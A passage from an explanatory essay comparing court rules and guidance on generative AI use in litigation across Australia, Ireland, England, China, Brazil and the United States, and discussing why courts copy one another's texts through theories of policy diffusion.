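Some of this text was written before the court took an interest in the subject. Its list of AI's errors ends with "confirmation that information is accurate if asked, even when it is not". New Zealand's judges had already used the same words, except with "confirm" in place of "confirmation", and the two clauses have a similarity score of 0.82.

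The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction* uses the firmest wording. Court users "must do the following", and the list is largely Singapore's. The phrase "proof-read any content" is closer to Singapore's version than to Victoria's, so the practice direction probably draws on the Singapore text, perhaps through the Commission's reprint. Singapore does not accept one AI tool's confirmation of another's output, but the family court relaxed this item and only forbids relying on generative AI alone to fact-check and proofread.

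The same direction differs from the Victorian court's 2024 advice that specialised legal tools are "more likely to be useful and reliable" than general ones. Under the direction, users of the family court must not assume that a tool is accurate because it is paid, commercial or private. Even if the Victorian court was right that specialised tools tend to be better than general ones, the family court's rule is safer, given how often the publishers' research tools went wrong in the Stanford study.

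The Supreme Court of Tasmania published its text after all of these, on 21 October 2026, and still called it guidelines. *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the court tells users to verify everything AI helped to prepare and to be ready to explain how they verified it, but does not ask for a certificate. The three areas where the court advises caution match the Federal Court's headings almost exactly.

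| | Federal Court, April 2026 | Family court, May 2026 | Tasmania, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Practice note | Practice direction | Guidelines |
| Verb | The court "expects" | "must" | The court expects |
| People | Anyone who appears or files, including witnesses and third parties under subpoena | All court users | All who produce documents for the court |
| Tools | Generative AI | All AI, even in products not described as AI; the checklist covers generative AI | Generative AI |
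| Proof | Disclosure in some evidence; otherwise an explanation if the court asks | Disclosure by experts; otherwise an explanation if the court asks | Disclosure by experts; otherwise an explanation if the court asks |
| Penalty | Costs, and questions about professional obligations | Disregarded material, costs or another penalty, referral to a regulator | Less weight or none for the document, adjournment or dismissal of the case, costs, referral, personal costs orders |

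Tasmania's guideline has the mildest title of these texts but lists the most severe consequences. It can do so because it creates no new powers. Courts could already order costs, ignore worthless documents and refer lawyers to their regulator, so the list is a warning about how the court may use those powers. The same is true of most of the penalties in the practice notes.

Coverage differs more than the table shows. According to Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?*, the texts in the Federal Court, Victoria and Western Australia apply to everyone before the court, while those in New South Wales and South Australia mainly address lawyers. Victoria also does not quite have the single text the Commission hoped for. Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) describes a separate practice note for that court, also based on the Commission's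 principles.

### Ireland's step back from disclosure

In Ireland, the duty to disclose AI use became weaker on its way into a practice direction. In *Guerin v O'Doherty*, Caroline Costello (2026), the President of the Court of Appeal, dismissed an appeal by a journalist who was defending a defamation claim without a lawyer. The journalist's written submissions cited cases that did not exist. Under the guidelines in her judgment, people who use AI in legal research "should expressly inform both the other parties and the court" in every case.

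Commentators read that "should" as a "must". Civil Litigation Brief's *Guidance for those using artificial intelligence to carry out legal research* (2026) said that a party in the Irish courts must disclose AI use, and Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* described an additional burden on both lawyers and people without a lawyer. Four months later the President of the High Court, David Barniville, issued Practice Direction HC142, which took effect on 1 September. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), it adopts most of Costello's guidelines but requires disclosure of AI use in general only when the court directs it.

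The High Court dropped routine disclosure of AI use in legal argument. Unless the court directs otherwise, however, every affidavit and witness statement must now open with a declaration that generative AI did not produce its substance.

McCann FitzGerald's account and Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI* (2026) contain enough of the practice direction's wording to show where some of it came from.

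| Subject | HC142 | Australian text |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a witness's evidence | "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" | New South Wales: "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting" |
| Checking inside an AI product | "original source material housed within a GenAI Tool" | Victoria: the same words |
| Manner of use | "responsibly and with due care" | Federal Court: "responsibly and with due care" |

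The first phrase is the distinctive Sydney wording that would have settled where the Caribbean bans came from. The second appeared in Victoria's practice note in May 2026, after Costello's judgment, so the High Court's drafters must have found it separately. They almost certainly had all three Australian texts in front of them.

HC142 also contains a procedure that the Australian texts mostly lack. A party who suspects an error in an opponent's document should first raise it with the opponent and go to the court only if there is no proper response. A party who finds an error in its own document must tell everyone without delay, supply a clean version and a marked-up one, and normally pay the resulting costs. A party who stays silent risks having the whole claim or defence struck out. Under the American Rule 11, by contrast, a lawyer who withdraws a bad filing in time can often escape any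 sanction.

### Northern Ireland and people without lawyers

Northern Ireland's practice direction takes effect on 6 January 2027, so no judge has enforced it yet. The barrister John Keers criticised it for burdening people without lawyers.

The criticism has merit wherever a verification duty covers everyone. A solicitor has research databases and knows how to read a judgment, while a person without a lawyer may have turned to a chatbot because they had neither. Free collections of judgments help people check whether a case exists, but they help much less in checking whether it supports the argument, which these rules usually also require.

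Courts have defended holding lawyers and people who represent themselves to one standard as fairer than having two. The Federal Court of Canada explained that its notice covers lawyers too because it would be unfair to place special duties only on people representing themselves. Victoria's County Court told the Commission that it could not see how to justify different standards for different parties. The state's legal regulator wanted separate guidance for people without lawyers, but the Commission chose one set of duties with some extra reminders for the profession.

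The same rule does not burden lawyers and people without lawyers equally, but courts can lighten the burden in how they write and apply the rule. Victoria's note names free sources for cases and legislation. The Irish law firm Beauchamps reported that Costello imposed no sanction in *Guerin*, partly because no guidance had been available to lay litigants when the defendant wrote her submissions. The practice directions have now removed that excuse. In Australia, Judge Porter has suggested that people without lawyers who recklessly file invented material may one day be in contempt of court.

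A rule that deters people from using AI can also do harm. A representative of Australia's family court described a man with limited reading and writing who had failed several times to produce a usable statement of claim. With ChatGPT he wrote one that was readable and structured, and he told the court he had used it. The court might have struck out his claim if he had not used the software.

### Other ways for guidance to gain force

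A judge can give guidance more force without changing its text by using it to decide what a competent lawyer should have known. Justice Elliott came close to doing this in Victoria. The High Court of England and Wales went further in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment on two cases in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist.

Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson reviewed the warnings that regulators, professional bodies and the judiciary had already published. Without needing a new rule, they concluded that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and that the duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. They referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings. They also thought that guidance alone was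 not enough, and expected the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure lawyers follow it.

This route is quick and reaches every lawyer in the jurisdiction at once, but the standard becomes clear only after someone has failed to meet it. It also works better against lawyers, who already have duties the court can rely on, than against litigants who have never heard of the guidance.

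Regulators can instead write the duty into the conduct rules they use to discipline lawyers. California's bar was considering such changes in 2026, but they would not be binding until the state's supreme court approved them.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission suggested a milder version in its *Recommendations*, asking the Law Council of Australia, the national body for the profession, to update the commentary on the solicitors' conduct rules to deal with AI. A commentary explains a rule without adding to it, so the update would clarify lawyers' existing duties.

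South Australia's judges approved guidelines on generative AI with effect from 1 January 2026, and the Supreme Court of South Australia announced in *Supreme Court issues guidelines for the use of Generative AI* (2026) that rules of court would "shortly" give them force for lawyers and litigants. If the rules simply refer to the guidelines, as the announcement implies, the guidelines can become binding without anyone rewriting their examples of proper and improper uses of AI as rules.

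### What drops out and what comes in

Elsewhere, courts are most likely to drop examples and encouragement when they make guidance binding. Victoria's 2024 guidelines recommended technology-assisted review, in which software learns from a small set of documents sorted by people and then finds relevant ones among thousands more. The court reported using AI of this kind "with good effect", wrote that its use "is to be encouraged", and pointed lawyers to the specialised databases in the state's law library. The practice note leaves out the recommendation of technology-assisted review and the definition of it.

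The omission could matter because the practice note defines AI more broadly, including systems that make predictions and recommendations, and requires everything "produced using AI" to be verified. A cautious lawyer might wonder whether that means rereading the thousands of documents that the software set aside. The court probably didn't intend this, and a separate practice note on technology was already in place, but the 2024 guidelines would have removed the doubt.

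Some encouragement to use AI survives when guidance becomes binding, but it tends to become permission or move into the opening lines. Victoria's note begins by acknowledging that AI can enhance access to justice, which the 2024 guidelines did not mention, and then allows people to use it "if they comply". The Federal Court "embraces" beneficial technology in its first paragraph and soon turns to the risks. The Victorian court left out a line from the Commission's model telling users that AI can save significant time.

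When guidance becomes binding, the explanations sometimes move to another document. The Federal Court of Australia put much of its explanatory material on a separate page, *Generative AI Resources*, reasoning that the technology changes too fast for a practice note to keep up. The court can update that page without reissuing the practice note, but someone who reads only the practice note will miss the explanations.

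The stricter texts add definitions, rules on confidential material, lists of penalties and a duty to explain one's checks on request. The definitions are of some use. Victoria now distinguishes public AI tools from closed ones, which keep a user's data in a controlled environment, and bars confidential information only from public tools. In 2024 it only warned that information given to an outside program might not be secure.

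A binding rule can still include the kind of explanation found in guidance. The family court's direction explains how generative AI works and why it can be biased, and it devotes several paragraphs to the dangers of leaking information from family or migration cases. The court also asks lawyers who have a suitable tool to share the benefit, for example by offering to produce a joint chronology that the other side would otherwise have to draft by hand.

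## Do the same words mean the same thing everywhere?

The duty to check citations spread mainly among English-speaking courts with a common legal tradition, so a lawyer in Melbourne can read Singapore's checklist and know roughly what a judge expects. Other terms have spread further. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which requires judicial AI to be fair, transparent and free from "discrimination and prejudice", much as the UNESCO and CEPEJ texts do. The court released its own English version at the same time, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Policy on AI Judicial Application*, so the English wording is its own.

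In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026), law scholars at the National University of Singapore, argued that this agreement is an illusion. They compared courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia with courts in China, and found that both groups use the same four terms (reliability, bias, transparency and procedural fairness) but attach different requirements to them.

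### Four words in two kinds of court

Reliability mostly concerns a particular document in common law courts and the whole court system in China. In common law courts, each side checks the other's citations, and the judge punishes whoever filed a false one. In October 2025, a federal judge in Oklahoma fined lawyers between $1,000 and $3,000 for citing fake cases. In China, court software is trained on official collections of judgments that leave out some controversial rulings, and a sentencing program recommends a range based on past sentences so that different courts punish similar crimes alike. A recommendation can be reliable in this sense and still be wrong for a particular defendant.

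Common law judges treat a biased tool as a violation of someone's rights. Lim and Akdemir cited a 2020 case in which the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, who had used facial recognition without properly checking it for racial or sex bias. Chinese officials, they argued, worry about unequal results mainly because these could provoke complaints, appeals or unrest. The officials responded with a database called "Same Case, Same Judgment", which shows judges earlier rulings in similar cases after officials have removed anomalies and politically sensitive decisions. The two sides differ less over inaccuracy, since any court would call a model faulty if its predictions were often wrong.

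In common law courts, transparency means informing the parties and the public, as with the disclosure that California's Rule 10.430 requires. Faxin 2.0, a national platform built into Chinese courts' case-handling software, mainly informs a judge's superiors. It shows the judge similar cases and, in a damages claim, the range of past awards. If the judge drafts an award outside that range, the system records a warning under the judge's name and may send the case for review. The parties see only the final judgment.

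Procedural fairness in England requires judges to give reasons, which the losing party can challenge on appeal. Shanghai's "206 system" instead checks the evidence in criminal cases against standard lists and flags gaps, so that police, prosecutors and judges follow the same steps. Lim and Akdemir cited a 2019 article that credited the system with cutting trial times by 20–30%. They also considered what happens if lawyers on both sides use similar AI tools and make similar arguments. This would damage a common law trial, where the judge relies on opponents to expose each other's mistakes, but suit a system that values uniform results.

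Most of the Chinese evidence describes how officials designed these systems. Lim and Akdemir acknowledged that practice may differ and that some judges may adjust a draft to satisfy the software while deciding much as they like.

Their comparison is also uneven. Many of the common law examples are rules about what lawyers file, while the Chinese ones are mostly software that courts provide to judges. The contrast is smaller where American courts use similar software. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after considering a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Loomis knew about the score but could not find out how the program had weighed the information about him, because the company kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because statistical studies had tested the program's overall accuracy.

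Chinese courts have begun to make rules about filings. Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government reports that in 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court required a lawyer to fully disclose AI use and then issued guidelines for everyone taking part in litigation. The same year, a Beijing court criticised the use of fake cases but punished nobody.

Lim and Akdemir described nothing in the common law courts comparable to Faxin's warnings, so those warnings remain the best evidence for their argument. Australian judges have even refused to accept statistics about a colleague's past decisions as proof of bias.

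### Three causes

The first reason Lim and Akdemir give for the different meanings is that courts understand efficiency differently. China has too few well-trained judges, especially outside the big cities, and software gives an inexperienced judge the same reference points as an expert. According to ThePrint, reforms in 2013–14 cut the number of judges from 200,000 to around 120,000 while caseloads grew. Common law judges are more concerned with protecting a system they think already works. In *Mata*, Castel listed the time wasted by the opposing party and the court among the harms of fake opinions.

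Efficiency cannot be the only cause, because American judges accept COMPAS on grounds of efficiency but condemn chatbots that invent cases. The second cause is political. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued that some technologies suit particular arrangements of power. Nuclear energy needs strict central control, for example, while households can run their own solar panels. Legal AI needs huge datasets, computing power and engineers, which favours large companies and states. That threatens common law judges, whose authority rests partly on discretion, but not Chinese judges, who work more like civil servants. Following the software may even protect a Chinese judge from blame for an unpopular ruling.

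Lim and Akdemir used eighteenth-century England to show how discretion supports authority. Parliament kept adding crimes punishable by death, yet officials carried out a shrinking share of death sentences because they pardoned so many people. These pardons made a harsh system look just and left the ruling class in control of it.

The third cause is control over legal records. Common law judges write the precedents that later judges must follow, and they decide what those precedents mean. Invented cases threaten that power, while risk scores are only advice to judges. Chinese judges never had the same control, so invented cases threaten them less.

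A simpler explanation is that common law judges may sound more alarmed because they see more fake precedents. Lim and Akdemir reported that about 89% of the cases in a worldwide database of AI fabrications come from common law countries. Precedents also bind common law judges, so a fake one misstates the law and could change the result. The political explanation is more convincing for Faxin, since a tool that reports judges to their superiors only makes sense where superiors are supposed to supervise individual decisions.

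### Legal tradition or political regime?

China differs from the common law countries in at least two ways. Its judges take the lead in investigating cases, as judges do in much of continental Europe, and it is a one-party state. Lim and Akdemir considered the objection that their comparison mixes the effects of these two differences. Comparing common law courts with those of a democracy such as France or Germany would show the effect of legal tradition alone.

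They replied, first, that shared words mislead people most where the systems behind them differ most, so China is the most revealing case. European democracies are likely to understand fairness and transparency much as common law countries do. Second, they argued that nobody can separate procedure from politics. They cited Mirjan Damaška, a comparative lawyer who linked trials run by the parties to a state that mainly settles disputes between individuals, and trials run by officials to a state that uses courts to carry out policy.

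The first reply justifies the choice of China. One clear example is enough to prove that the same word can hide different demands, though an extreme example cannot show how often this happens. But accepting this reply also means accepting much of the objection. If French and German judges understand "transparency" roughly as English judges do, then political regime probably explains the Chinese difference better than legal tradition does. The shared vocabulary would also be less likely to hide such differences in CEPEJ's European guidelines than in UNESCO's worldwide ones.

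The second reply is weaker. Politics may have shaped how trials developed, but Germany has both judge-led trials and independent courts, so trial structure and politics can be separated. Lim and Akdemir separated them later in the article, when they suggested that judges in civil law countries (where law centres on codes, not precedent) are readier to use AI, and gave Brazil and Argentina as examples.

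They were more persuasive in answering another objection, that China's conception of the rule of law makes any comparison inappropriate. They replied that describing how Chinese courts use a word does not endorse it, and that diplomats negotiating shared rules need to know how those courts use it.

### Watson and Legrand

Comparative lawyers have argued about borrowed words since the 1970s. They call a rule or concept borrowed from another legal system a legal transplant. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that rules move easily, even between very different societies, and that most legal change comes from borrowing. Much of Europe, for example, built its private law on Roman law.

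Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, replied in the 1990s that only a rule's words move from one legal system to another, because people give the rule its meaning through their habits and assumptions, which stay behind. Lim and Akdemir draw on Legrand, and on the view that rules are just the "outward manifestation" of a legal culture.

Watson accepted that a borrowed rule could have different effects in a new jurisdiction, and he and Legrand disagreed partly about whether a rule with new effects is still the same rule. But Watson's view suggests that a borrowed rule should still require roughly what it required before, while Legrand's suggests that even identical wording should require something different, for reasons that do not appear in the text.

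### "High risk" in Europe and Brazil

Brazil is a good test case. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, replaced its 2020 rules on AI with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (CNJ, 2025). The new resolution bans some uses and sorts others into high and low risk. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) called the scheme "similar to the E.U. AI Act". Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who belonged to the CNJ's working group on generative AI.

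The resolution never mentions the AI Act, but its annex contains strong signs of borrowing. Under the Act, a system is high risk if it helps judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Article 6 makes exceptions for tools that:

- do a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions
- prepare for an assessment that would itself count as high risk

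All four exceptions appear in Brazil's list of low-risk uses, the second and fourth in a single item. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at all four independently, though both might have thought of exempting procedural tasks.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's Resolution 615 | China's 2022 opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Statute | Binding on courts, with non-disciplinary monitoring | Judicial policy |
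| High-risk court uses | Helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law | Weighing evidence, classifying facts as crimes, drawing conclusions about how the law applies, profiling people, some biometric monitoring | No risk classes |
| What "high risk" requires | Risk management, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight | Audits, monitoring and a published impact assessment; no private or outside generative AI | Does not apply; ethics, compliance and security reviews cover judicial AI in general |
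| Human oversight | Trained people who know about automation bias and can override the system | The judge can change any AI output and remains fully responsible | The judge decides whether to use AI and remains accountable |

The label "high risk" covers less in Brazil than in Europe. A court in Rio de Janeiro uses a GPT-4-based system called ASSIS to draft rulings in the style of individual judges. Under the resolution, drafting is low risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. In Europe, a tool that drafts the legal reasoning in a judgment would probably count as high risk, because it helps to apply the law to the facts. The difference matters to Brazilian judges who pay for their own chatbots. These judges may not use a chatbot to weigh evidence, but they may ask it for a summary to help them weigh the evidence themselves.

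Brazil is stricter on other points. The AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Brazil's ban on using such predictions to justify court decisions has no "solely", so it might well rule out a tool like COMPAS. If so, a civil law country has banned something that a common law court allowed, which does not fit neatly with the idea that civil law judges have fewer reservations about AI.

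Most of this supports Watson. Brazil adopted the EU's categories, and the annex shows where its drafters changed them. A practical motive is enough to explain the main change, without assuming a deep difference in legal culture. Brazil has the highest litigation rate in the world, according to Ferrari and colleagues, so its courts have a strong reason to make AI drafting easy.

The exception for detecting patterns gives Legrand some support. The AI Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their own usual grading. Brazil's version is for use inside a court and for making case law more uniform. Nearly the same phrase therefore refers to comparing people with themselves in one text and comparing judges with one another in the other. China's opinions also encourage courts to develop software that warns of "deviation" from the standards for deciding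 cases, and Faxin gives such warnings. Brazil's text bars such tools from replacing a person's assessment, but does not make clear what happens to a judge whom the software flags.

### What "human oversight" requires

Taken alone, the Chinese text on human oversight is as strict as the English and Brazilian ones. AI may not replace a judge's decision "in any case", however advanced it becomes, and users may refuse its help or stop using it at any time. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Zhang Jun, the court's president, repeated that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

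But the same article allows people to use AI results for "judicial supervision and management". A judge can ignore a recommendation, but the software can alert the judge's superiors. Lim and Akdemir concluded that human oversight in common law courts means judges correct the AI, while in China it means supervisors correct judges who depart from its recommendations. That goes a little too far, since Chinese judges do have a right to overrule the AI. However, the right is weaker because using it leaves a record in the judge's performance file.

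Written rules on transparency also differ. China's rules require AI systems to be open to examination by "relevant authoritative entities" but do not mention the parties. Brazil's rules fall between the two models that Lim and Akdemir described. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit reports and may ask the national AI committee to consider further audits, though their representatives on the committee cannot vote. Judges may choose whether to mention in a judgment that generative AI helped to write it. The court's internal system records this automatically, but the losing party may not know.

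Meaning can also change within one country. In a September 2024 draft, the CNJ (2024) called for "effective and adequate" human supervision that took account of the risk. The final resolution adds that supervision should be periodic and that courts may adjust it to the level of automation. The drafters also removed "intelligibility" from the list of principles but kept "explainability". Both changes look like ordinary results of consultation, since the CNJ held a public hearing in the same month as the draft, and they have little to do with legal culture.

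### Stating what each term means

Lim and Akdemir recommend "frame reflective reciprocal translation" rather than a single global definition. The approach comes from Donald Schön and Martin Rein, who studied why some policy disputes never end. They thought that each side starts from unstated assumptions about what the problem is, and that each should learn to restate the other's concerns in its own terms.

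Chinese and common law courts could borrow some practices from each other. Chinese courts could show parties the main factors behind a recommendation and let them object before the judge decides. Common law courts could run their own AI system, compare the parties' arguments with its results and disclose the comparison. In the second case, a judge who sees the system's answer may find it hard to move far from it, a risk Lim and Akdemir describe earlier in their article.

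For international agreements, they proposed five steps:

1. Each country files a compulsory "local meaning statement" explaining what it takes terms such as "transparency" to require.
2. Existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles, gain glossaries.
3. Countries report regularly on what they do in practice, as they already do on human rights at the United Nations.
4. Existing bodies, including UNESCO, run the process.
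5. Judges from different systems meet to discuss where their understandings differ.

Meaning statements would be easy to write, and they would have helped with "high risk" by showing readers that Brazil's category is narrower than Europe's. They would help less with "human oversight" in China, because the Supreme People's Court could truthfully file the article that lets judges refuse AI's help and leave out the warnings to judges' superiors. Regular reports would be more useful, provided that outsiders could check them against what the software records when a judge disagrees with it.

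## Why do courts and bars copy one another?

Most courts and bar associations borrowed guidance on generative AI before anyone could tell whether it worked, so little of the copying can have come from drafters comparing results and keeping what succeeded. Political scientists who study how policies spread offer three other explanations: governments imitate those they admire, compete with rivals, or give way to pressure from above. Courts and bars may also write similar rules without influencing each other, because lawyers everywhere have similar duties.

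### What each explanation predicts

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested the four explanations on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished learning, in which the copier looks at a policy and its effects, from imitation, in which the copier looks at who adopted it, like a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

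Nobody can observe a city council's motives directly, so Shipan and Volden used indirect measures. For learning, they measured the share of the state's population already living under a local smoking restriction. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city had one. For competition, they used the population of nearby cities without a restriction, where smokers might take their business. For pressure, they used state laws.

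With all four in one model, a city's odds of adopting a restriction were about 58% higher if its nearest larger neighbour already had it. When they used the neighbour's position from two years earlier, the figure fell to about 28%, while the coefficient for learning shrank by less than a quarter. This fits the idea that imitators act quickly or not at all. They also found that larger cities learned more and imitated less.

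Shipan and Volden's measure of learning depends on evidence that a policy works. Cities seldom repealed smoking restrictions, and health studies had found that the restrictions worked, so councils could learn from other cities' success. Shipan and Volden warned that it is harder to tell what governments are learning from each other where such evidence is limited. No court had comparable evidence about AI guidance in 2023.

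In *The iron cage revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field grow alike. They attributed this to coercive pressure from bodies that an organisation depends on, copying in response to uncertainty, and the influence of professions, whose members share training and standards. They thought the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force making organisations alike. Their account fits the law, where judges and bar committees belong to one profession and faced a technology that few of them understood.

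| Explanation | Timing | Choice of source | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Slow, because drafters wait for results | Whichever text worked best | Drafters drop what failed |
| Imitation | Fast, often before results exist | A prestigious or well-known body | Irrelevant details survive |
| Competition | Soon after a rival acts | Courts that want the same cases | Drafters follow rivals' changes |
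| Pressure from above | Just after an order or deadline | Whatever the higher body prescribes or accepts | When the higher body changes its demands |
| Shared duties | Whenever the problem reaches each body | None, so the wording differs | Each body revises separately |

The last column extends these theories, since Shipan and Volden studied only whether and when cities adopted a restriction. In their research review *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) do not count pressure from above as diffusion, because a government under orders is not responding to its peers' choices. They also expect imitation to be more common among late adopters than early ones, since a policy that many others have adopted starts to look like the proper thing to do.

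### Who drafted, and who had met

New Zealand's judges, whose text influenced several others, kept the drafting within the courts and government. Their advisory group had members from the senior courts, the District Court, judicial support staff, court registries and the Ministry of Justice. The Chief Justice's office gave this list when a reporter asked whether the group included anyone from industry or any independent researchers, according to RNZ's *Group to look at how artificial intelligence could intersect with the courts* (2023). Outsiders commented on the first draft, which the group showed to interested lawyers, academics and senior people from community law centres before consulting more widely.

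They were responding to a problem at home. In March 2023, before Castel's ruling in *Mata*, New Zealand's Law Society reported that lawyers were asking its libraries for cases a chatbot had invented.

Justice Paul Radich, who chaired the group, said justice was best served if "a consistent approach to these issues is taken across judicial forums", according to the New Zealand Bar Association's *Judiciary publishes Guidelines for use of Generative AI in Courts and Tribunals*. He was talking about New Zealand's own institutions. The guidelines cover all its courts, the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, and 28 other tribunals and authorities that adopted them. His reason for wanting one text explains why those tribunals took the judges' guidelines, but not why English judges did.

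Governments may match their neighbours because uniformity itself is useful, as with roads or railways that cross a border. Shipan and Volden's theory can include this motive under competition. A lawyer who appears in several courts also benefits from a single rule, and New York's committee made much the same argument for a statewide policy.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, an English judge, described his country's guidelines for judges to judges from elsewhere in April 2024. According to the summary in SIFoCC's *Report of the Fifth Full Meeting* (2025), he said they were "heavily influenced by the approach in New Zealand". This confirms the link that the shared wording had made likely.

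The Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts (SIFoCC) brings senior judges together about every 18 months to share good practice. Generative AI was not on its agenda in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, but it was the opening theme of the April 2024 meeting in Doha, Qatar. More than 170 judges from 56 jurisdictions took part in that meeting, in person or online, and many of them had a role in guidance or rulings on AI before or afterwards.

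| Judge at the Doha meeting | Connection with AI in court |
|---|---|
| P. Kevin Castel, New York | Decided *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 |
| Andrew Bell, New South Wales | Issued the practice note of November 2024 |
| Isabela Ferrari, Brazil (online) | Sat on the working group on generative AI for Brazil's courts |
| Bryan Sykes, Jamaica | Chief Justice; Jamaica's practice direction followed in September 2025 |
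| Joseph Zayas, New York | Signed the policy against routine disclosure in March 2026 |
| David Barniville, Ireland | Issued the High Court's practice direction in 2026 |

Bell co-chaired the session on AI with Ian Gault, a New Zealand judge, and Frances Kirkham of Qatar's international court. Barniville's presence is the most suggestive, because his practice direction later reused Bell's distinctive phrase about "altering, embellishing, strengthening" evidence. He cannot have picked up the phrase in Doha, since Bell's note did not appear until seven months later. But a judge who knows Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, is more likely to look at what the courts in Sydney have done.

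Attendance proves little by itself, because so many jurisdictions were there. In the Caribbean, the link between attendance and bans is weak. Judges from Jamaica and from Turks and Caicos attended, and both places later banned AI in witness statements. Neither Belize nor Trinidad and Tobago is on the list of attendees. Belize has no reported ban, but Trinidad and Tobago does not allow AI to generate evidence.

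The meeting did not produce agreement either. Bell later issued one of the strictest rules anywhere, while Zayas signed a policy that spares lawyers from routine disclosure. In discussion, the judges favoured adopting the best international practice, adapted to local conditions, until countries could agree on basic principles. The meeting's summary warned that without harmonised approaches courts risked "a patchwork of practice or regulations". SIFoCC discussed AI again in Delhi in November 2025, by which time it had 67 members. It has published common principles on case management, but it lists no publications on AI.

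### How the explanations fare

In the table below, "good" means that a case matches most of an explanation's predictions, "partial" means that it matches some, and a dash means that there is little sign of a match. The fourth column includes the wish for uniformity.

| Case | Learning | Imitation | Competition | Pressure | Shared duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English judges' use of New Zealand's text | – | Good | – | – | Partial |
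| Texas county orders modelled on Judge Starr's | – | Good | – | – | Partial |
| Mississippi's use of the American Bar Association's analysis | – | Good | – | – | Partial |
| New York's policy against disclosure | Partial | – | Partial | – | Partial |
| Victoria's practice note | Partial | Partial | – | – | Partial |
| Colombia's guidelines for judges | – | Partial | – | Good | Partial |
| New South Wales District Court's adoption of Bell's note | – | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
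| California's and Florida's first texts | – | – | – | – | Good |

No case gets a "good" rating for learning, although courts learned about the problem very quickly. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe policymakers who take shortcuts and rely on highly visible examples, and *Mata* was one. Both the Indian and American speakers cited it at Doha. The report's summary of the American update dates the case to early 2024, even though Castel, who decided it in June 2023, was one of the speakers. Courts could learn from *Mata* that lawyers were filing invented cases, but not whether a certificate, a warning or a ban would stop them.

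New York comes closest to learning about remedies. It acted almost three years after Starr's order, and by then its committee had read dozens of other judges' rules and objections to them. But the committee was weighing arguments and the confusion caused by conflicting rules, and had no figures on whether disclosure reduced errors. Similarly, when the Victorian Law Reform Commission tabulated foreign guidance, it could compare what the texts required, but its only evidence about effects was a local survey showing that most lawyers had not read the Victorian court's guidelines.

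Imitation fits the Texas county judges best, because they reused Starr's wording and added examples that made little sense. Mississippi's committee likewise adopted all of the American Bar Association's advice, including its flaw. The judges and the committee also have fewer resources than those they copied, as Shipan and Volden's results would suggest.

England's judges followed New Zealand, a much smaller country, which does not fit the theory's claim that places copy larger ones. New Zealand had a finished draft when others had nothing, and being early seems to have mattered more than size. Queensland was still using the New Zealand and English wording in September 2025, 21 months after both appeared, which is oddly late for imitation. A city that wants to look like its neighbour has to act while the neighbour's policy is news, but a published text stays on a website until someone needs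 it. Queensland's drafters also removed the outdated product names, so they were reading what they copied.

Competition is the explanation with the least support. Commercial courts compete for international cases, and Sir Robin Knowles, the English judge responsible for SIFoCC's daily work, told the Doha meeting that without the forum this competition "could so easily be negative". If courts were competing over AI, some would presumably relax their rules to attract companies that want cheaper litigation. Bell instead made strict rules and was proud of them. When he loosened his rule on confidential documents, he was answering objections from law firms, and there is no sign that he feared losing cases to Melbourne or Singapore.

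Pressure from above often determined when a body acted but not what it wrote. Colombia's Constitutional Court set a four-month deadline for guidance, but much of the detailed wording was copied from UNESCO, which has no authority over Colombian judges. The District Court of New South Wales is harder to classify because it committed itself to following a higher court's note, including any future changes, apparently by choice.

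In the American smoking study, state pressure on cities mostly worked by stopping them from acting. State laws that overrode local ones cut a city's odds of adopting its own restriction by about 94%. The Illinois and New York policies against requiring disclosure have a similar purpose, though New York's is much weaker because judges may still write their own rules.

Shared duties are rated at least "partial" almost everywhere. They are enough to explain the first texts from California and Florida, and probably those from Manitoba and Yukon, which appeared close together but show little sign of copying. Shipan and Volden controlled for features such as a city's income, education and number of health workers, so that they would not mistake similarity between cities for copying. A study of courts would need similar controls, perhaps the number of invented citations each court had seen or the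 share of litigants without lawyers, but nobody appears to have assembled that data.

### How researchers measure copied laws

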